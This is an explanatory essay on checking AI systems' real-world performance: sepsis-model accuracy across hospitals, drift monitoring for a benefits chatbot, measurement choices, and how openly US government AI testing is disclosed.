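Reweighting leaves the model alone and only corrects the estimate of its accuracy for a new mix of cases. Recalibration changes the model's output to fit local rates. If sepsis is rarer at the second hospital, the correction is:

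corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of sepsis at the new hospital / odds of sepsis at the old one)

Suppose 8% of patients had sepsis at the old hospital and 2% have it at the new one. If the model gives a patient a 30% risk, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.235, which is the odds of sepsis at the new hospital divided by the odds at the old one, gives 0.10, or a risk of about 9%. The correction is exact if septic patients look the same at both hospitals and patients without sepsis do too. It lowers every patient's estimated risk but keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't help a model that often ranks healthy patients above sick ones.

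Differences in recording are sometimes easy to fix. If the second hospital's thermometers always read half a degree high, somebody can subtract the difference. But if the hospital doesn't take a reading, no adjustment to the score will replace it. A changed relation is the most dangerous of the three because the incoming data may look exactly as before. After the legislature changes the income limit, applicants ask the same questions, but some of the old answers are now wrong. Reweighting last year's test result would then give a precise estimate of performance under the old limit.

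### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually score such models by AUROC (another name for AUC), which here is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on their own hospital's patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the model did perform as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals.

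One suspected fault was that the model treated antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected the doctor's judgement, and its accuracy would have depended on local prescribing habits.

Epic's second version, from 2022, avoids some of these faults and lets each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems.

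| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were reasonably accurate. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study can't show how the model performs without tuning. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

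The second row shows why a hospital can't copy another hospital's alert threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would get more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

The last row is partly a matter of recording. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no dependable score until a blood count arrives, and the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. If we count those patients as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Recalibration wouldn't close that gap, though a faster laboratory might. (An alert would have come too late to give much warning to these patients anyway.)

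The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is at a site. With Oregon's accuracy, about 26% of flagged patients have sepsis when 6.4% of all patients do. If 1.8% of all patients had sepsis, as at MetroHealth, only 8% of flagged patients would have it at the same accuracy.

AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, but it can change with the mix of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, where staff did not see its scores. AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and most of those patients were presumably easy to tell apart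 from septic ones. Emory and MetroHealth had the shortest typical stays of the four systems, at about five hours, so easy cases may explain some of their lead.

### How far results fall elsewhere

Judging how common such differences are requires evidence from more than one product. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that warn when intensive care patients are about to deteriorate. Researchers had tested only 84 of the models (15%) on data from a hospital outside the development set. AUROC was lower there by 0.037 on average, but the changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, and almost half of these models lost more than 0.05.

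AUROC can also miss a serious failure. In a 2019 sepsis contest that the review describes, AUROC fell only mildly at the new hospital, but the predictions were worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

Of the 84 studies, 83% used one or both of the same two public US datasets, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears. Researchers may also have been more willing to test a model elsewhere if they had designed it to work in more than one hospital. In that case, the untested models would probably lose more performance at a new hospital.

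A more recent meta-analysis, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, shows how an average can mislead by hiding variation between studies. In 22 studies of models that predicted sepsis more than four hours ahead, the pooled AUROC was 0.926. The 95% confidence interval for that average was 0.897 to 0.948, but the prediction interval, which describes what a new study might find, was 0.685 to 0.986. A hospital about to install one of these models should look at the prediction interval.

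Some models keep their accuracy on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a chest scan model that distinguished Covid-19, influenza and healthy lungs with an AUROC of 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on outside data. The AUROC of a prostate scan product fell from 0.95 to 0.91, but the share of cancers it found hardly changed (96% and 95%). A brain lesion model scored 0.933 on outside scans when its developers had added computer-generated images to the training data, and 0.836 when they had not. Developers can therefore sometimes prepare a model for unfamiliar scans before deployment.

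How well Parkinson's disease models perform on new data depends heavily on the type of data they use. Among the studies in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, several models that read brain scans or brainwaves lost little or no performance on outside data. One voice model's score fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. The accuracy of a model of movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when researchers tested it on languages it had not been trained on, so in some languages it did worse than guessing. The county should expect similar trouble if it tests a voice version of its chatbot with English speakers and then offers it in Spanish.

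In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, a study of heart sounds, two simple models scored 0.67 and 0.69 on internal data but about 0.31 and 0.32 on one outside dataset. Those outside scores are well below chance, meaning that the models usually ranked the two groups of recordings the wrong way round. A changed relation between sound and label is a more likely cause than a different mix of patients, which would not normally reverse the ranking. The two datasets may have differed in how people made the recordings or assigned the labels.

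### From the laboratory to daily use

General-purpose models have no equivalent of these hospital-by-hospital comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in use. It concludes that benchmark scores alone don't reliably predict what a model will do, and that testers can't anticipate every failure because people use the models in so many ways. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. The study is good evidence that high scores don't rule out unsafe answers, but the number of interactions doesn't show how often such answers occurred.

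Part of the gap can appear before anyone uses the product. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that a result in one format didn't predict the size of the difference. A vendor that tests its chatbot only with multiple-choice questions may therefore be wrong about how safe the chatbot is in conversation, even if the model and topics are the same.

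As a remedy, most specialists recommend continuing to measure performance after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report from March, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the difficulties of doing this from 87 papers and three workshops, which included staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The report lists difficulties that people reported, so it can't show how often each one occurs.

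Participants said that organisations often lack a baseline record of how well the system worked at the start and a threshold for deciding that it has become worse. Pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy users. Some employees use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see. Logs that would help an outside investigator may contain personal data that the company cannot legally share. NIST lists how often to monitor as an open question.

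### When the true outcome arrives late

Drift is a gradual change in a system's accuracy or in the data it receives. Comparing the system's answers with outcomes can reveal drift, but Rao and colleagues report that outcome data are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, the county might not learn that the chatbot gave bad advice until a family wins an appeal nine months later.

In the meantime, the agency can monitor the chatbot's inputs and outputs. If questions about self-employment double, or the chatbot starts handing half as many cases to caseworkers, something has changed. These signals are available the same day and don't require knowing the correct answers. But they can raise false alarms and miss real failures. A seasonal rush of students may do no harm, while a new income limit makes the answers wrong even though the questions look the same.

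A small random audit provides more direct evidence. Suppose the chatbot is normally right 90% of the time, and caseworkers check 50 random conversations a week. They raise an alarm if the share of correct answers is so low that it would occur by chance only about one time in 40 if accuracy were still 90%. If accuracy drops to 85%, one week's audit has only about a 20% chance of raising the alarm. Pooling four weeks raises that to about 60%. Weekly checks would also produce roughly one false alarm a year, so the county should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Checking a new, larger sample would be a sensible first step.

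Later outcomes are still a useful check on the audit if the county records each one under the date of the conversation. If it uses the date of the appeal, a mistake made in March and appealed in December will look like a December problem.

Performance doesn't always drift after deployment. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's accuracy for each week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and found no drift. However, the hospitals kept the model's version and settings fixed throughout, and the period didn't include a winter.

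### What a silent update does to an old result

Chatbot vendors seldom keep a version fixed for long and may not announce every change. After a change, an old test result describes a product the county no longer has. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before staff began using them.

The county can rerun its own 500 questions every month and whenever it hears of an update. To see what changed, it needs the old results for each question as well as the total, because a rise from 455 correct answers to 460 may include 40 newly correct answers and 35 newly wrong ones, mostly about disability payments.

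Comparing the monthly rerun with the weekly audit also helps to identify why results have changed. If both get worse, the product has probably changed. If the rerun stays at 91% while the audit result falls, the applicants or the rules are more likely to have changed. This comparison works only if somebody keeps the answer key up to date.

A company with detailed logs of AI use may still not know which model its staff used. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on such logs from a software company over a period that included three major model releases. The logs didn't record the model, so the researchers couldn't tell when any programmer had switched to a new one.

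### The choice of outcome

The same system can look very good or mediocre depending on what researchers count. Dutta and colleagues scored one model on the same patients using three official definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. The choice between counting visits and counting predictions can matter even more. For the second version of Epic's model at Emory, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 when they counted each hospital visit once and 0.76 when they counted every prediction during the stay separately. The first figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse deciding whether to act on a score.

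The same lesson holds on a larger scale in programming, where tools log nearly everything. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

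| What they counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity rose by 180% but releases rose by 30%, so the apparent gain depends on which measure is reported. They attribute the difference to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare each release. In most of the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

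He et al. studied 802 programmers at one company, whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active programmer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were checking a smaller share of changes. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered most of the pull requests that no human reviewed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also didn't measure releases as Demirer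 and colleagues did, so twice as many changes may have meant far less than twice as much finished software.

### Causes, and failures nobody records

Even the doubling is not all due to AI. The programmers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and they may have started sooner or used them more when they expected a busy month. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each programmer's output after adoption with the change among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose on adoption by an average of about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. Their main estimate, which allows the gain to grow with use, is that output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, and the researchers can't tell whether better models, pressure from management or something else caused it. A randomised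 trial could have separated some of these causes.

The same difficulty arises with the four sepsis sites. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections that begin before patients reach hospital, and worse in specialist centres with complicated patients. Both explanations are plausible, but the four sites differ in too many ways for us to tell which is right.

Missing records are a worse problem, because they tend to make a system look better than it is. The research definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom staff ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60. Staff test and treat those 60, along with 30 of the other 40 whom they notice on their own. The records then show 90 cases, so the model appears to have caught 67% of them instead of the true 60%. The ten patients everybody missed are recorded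 as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to flag them is counted as correct.

Alerts can also distort the records in the other direction. A false alarm may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which can cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis and the alarm to be counted as correct. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* described this feedback in 2020 for another product, Sepsis Watch, and warned that it complicates retraining. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the four systems installed Epic's second version. This is only partly reassuring, because all four had already been using alerts from the first version. A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham removes the feedback, but the records still miss patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

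One participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that public collections of AI incidents have a similar gap because they depend so much on news coverage. They will include a chatbot that insults a senator but probably miss one that tells eligible families not to apply. Those families file no application, so the county has nothing to check and nobody appeals. To find them, caseworkers would have to phone a random sample of people who used the chatbot and never applied, and check whether they had been eligible.

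## Which results outsiders can check

Organisers of AI tests must decide how much to publish about each result. Outsiders need the method and the test items to judge whether the test was any good, the result for each item to recalculate the score, and the model version to know which product the score describes. It also helps to know who paid for the test, who chose the tester, and what either stood to gain.

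None of the main public programmes discloses all of this. The table covers their main reports, and some programmes may have released more data separately.

| Programme | Method | Items | Result for each item | Model or product | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITE (NIST's hidden tests) | Yes | No | No | First model not named | Submitters' names promised |
| ARIA pilot | Yes | Examples | Partly | Described by function | Unclear |
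| International network's exercises | Yes | Partly | Mostly totals | Named in the first, mostly letters later | Institutes named |
| CAISI's model assessments | Partly | Partly | Mostly totals | Chinese models named, US models not always | Agreements described in outline |
| White House framework | No | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore's pilot (hospital case) | Yes | No | No | Described | Hospital and tester named |
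| AI Airlock (TORTUS case) | Yes | Partly | No | Named | Company tested its own product |

The EU's test sites are missing because they publish no ratings to check.

In December 2025 CAISI published a chart showing how far several models repeated the Chinese government's talking points. Below the chart, NIST warned that the scores were not directly comparable with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek, because it had since added questions to the test. Without this small disclosure, readers could have mistaken a change in the test for a difference between models.

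### The American record in 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that testers can measure what it can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

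The public has seen few of the results. One published assessment put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Then on 10 June Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter.

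The halt wasn't complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. On 23 July the American and British institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It includes a chart with error bars for a test of whether models can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3, also Chinese, scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment didn't name the American models. If there were three, they could all have scored about 76%, or one could have scored 95% and the others about 67%.

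These two publications would fit an order that covered only American models, but no public document confirms such an order. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This claim is too broad if it includes research on methods, since NIST published the centre's draft on measuring uplift later that month.

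The government has disclosed even less about its newer review process. Executive Order 14409, from June, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it, and no outside body checks either decision.

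On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary testing framework. It didn't release the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the tests cover AI models' hacking abilities. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

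Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group acted because the public doesn't know what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it rests on. Allen also says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes beyond the public evidence. The framework is officially voluntary, but outsiders can't check how free developers are to refuse.

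The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But in early November, The Information reported that the government had still declined to produce the key documents.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The records are the framework itself (seven pages, dated 31 July), a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government argues that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", and that some records contain confidential business information or protected internal advice.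 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments by 6 November.

### Secret questions and secret rules

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Hidden questions stay useful because developers can't train on them, and publishing a detailed test of hacking or weapons knowledge could help someone do harm. Confidentiality probably also gives testers better access. A developer that lends the government an unreleased model without safeguards has good reason to want time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers would withdraw if the centre published only overall scores, some months after testing.

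Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes that the testers missed, such as the faulty scoring program for MATH. It helps laboratories trace their disagreements, as the American and Singaporean institutes did by comparing code. If each had kept its method secret, they could not have found out why their results differed. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, objects to secrecy on political grounds, and told Marcus that secret review rules are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

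The arguments for secrecy are stronger for test questions and dangerous details than for rules about who takes part, who decides and how a developer can challenge a result. A seven-page framework is too short to contain a full set of test questions, so the government could probably publish at least some of it. The government says it can't separate out any part for release. It may be right if the document discusses classified thresholds throughout, but only a judge or someone else with access could check.

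### What partial disclosure would show

Testers can disclose some parts of a test and protect others. They can, for example, release the result for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes making this the norm, with records of the item, the exact prompt, the model's settings, its response and the score. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive in this form with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

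Such records let readers do calculations that totals don't allow. Suppose chatbot A fails 45 of the 500 benefits questions and chatbot B fails 55. If B fails the same 45 as A and ten more, all ten disagreements favour A. If the chatbots were equally good, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. But the same totals could also arise if the two chatbots fail entirely different questions, which gives 100 disagreements, split 55 to 45. A difference of ten is then only one standard error and could easily be luck.

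A buyer could also reweight the result to match its own mix of applicants, for example by language.

The main objection is contamination, since publishing the questions lets developers train on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that this problem is manageable. One compromise would be to publish a code number, a category and a score for each item, but not its text. Readers could then do both of the calculations above, but they couldn't look for errors in the answer key and would have to trust that the responses came from the stated model.

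Another option is to let approved outsiders inspect a secret test. For the classified benchmark, the Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and experience in the field. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The public could verify that a named organisation outside the NSA had reviewed the test, but would have to take its conclusion on trust. The centres would be more independent of AI developers than of the government, because they don't depend on developers for money, whereas the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them under the proposal.

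Privacy-preserving software could reduce how much testers and developers have to reveal to each other. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) dates its agreement with OpenMined to 27 March 2026. The agreement covers cases in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, so it could in principle protect the tester's questions as well as the developer's secrets. In a typical arrangement, each side keeps its own files, both approve the program that will run on them, and the program outputs only the agreed result.

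That protects the two parties but doesn't by itself give readers anything to check. Readers would learn more if the parties also published the program and a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Once NIST retired the questions and released them, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that they were the ones it had used. An auditor with access to the model could check its version the same way.

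### Who pays the tester, and who can say no

The Federation of American Scientists' other proposal, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is about who chooses the tester. A testing firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The paper overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms they select. Government institutes also run tests, and Moonshot did not pick the two institutes that assessed Kimi K3.

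Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. A reader could then verify that an auditor was accredited and that the developer hadn't chosen it. To check the score, the reader would also need the method and the results, so the clearinghouse would have to require their publication. The value of accreditation also depends on the standards behind it, and many of the testing methods are still immature. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out.

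Public funding removes the commercial pressure but can bring political pressure. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When the centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek's models may well have been behind, but readers have more reason to want the underlying data when the official who oversees the centre publicly welcomes its findings.

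The centre has also moved closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. It also said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who head two of the offices that Protect Democracy is suing, to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and funding. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but so few reports have been published that outsiders would have trouble detecting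 a change.

Developers also affect the record by deciding whether to take part. The June executive order relies on them to volunteer their models, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what they would get in return. A developer that releases its model's weights has less choice, because anyone can download the model and test it. This may be one reason so many of the centre's public assessments are of Chinese models with open weights.

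Voluntary testing can be misleading even if every published score is accurate. Suppose ten vendors sell benefits chatbots with true accuracies of 72, 76, 80, 84, 88, 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94%, and the four weakest decline a public test. The six published scores average about 91%, while the average for all ten is 86%. A larger test of the six would not correct this. A public register of every test begun and every invitation declined would at least show how many results were missing.

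Unlike NIST, the county can refuse to buy, so it could make the contract conditional on the vendor naming the model version and handing over its full test records. Some vendors would decline, perhaps only because of the cost, and the county would then have to decide whether it could do without them.
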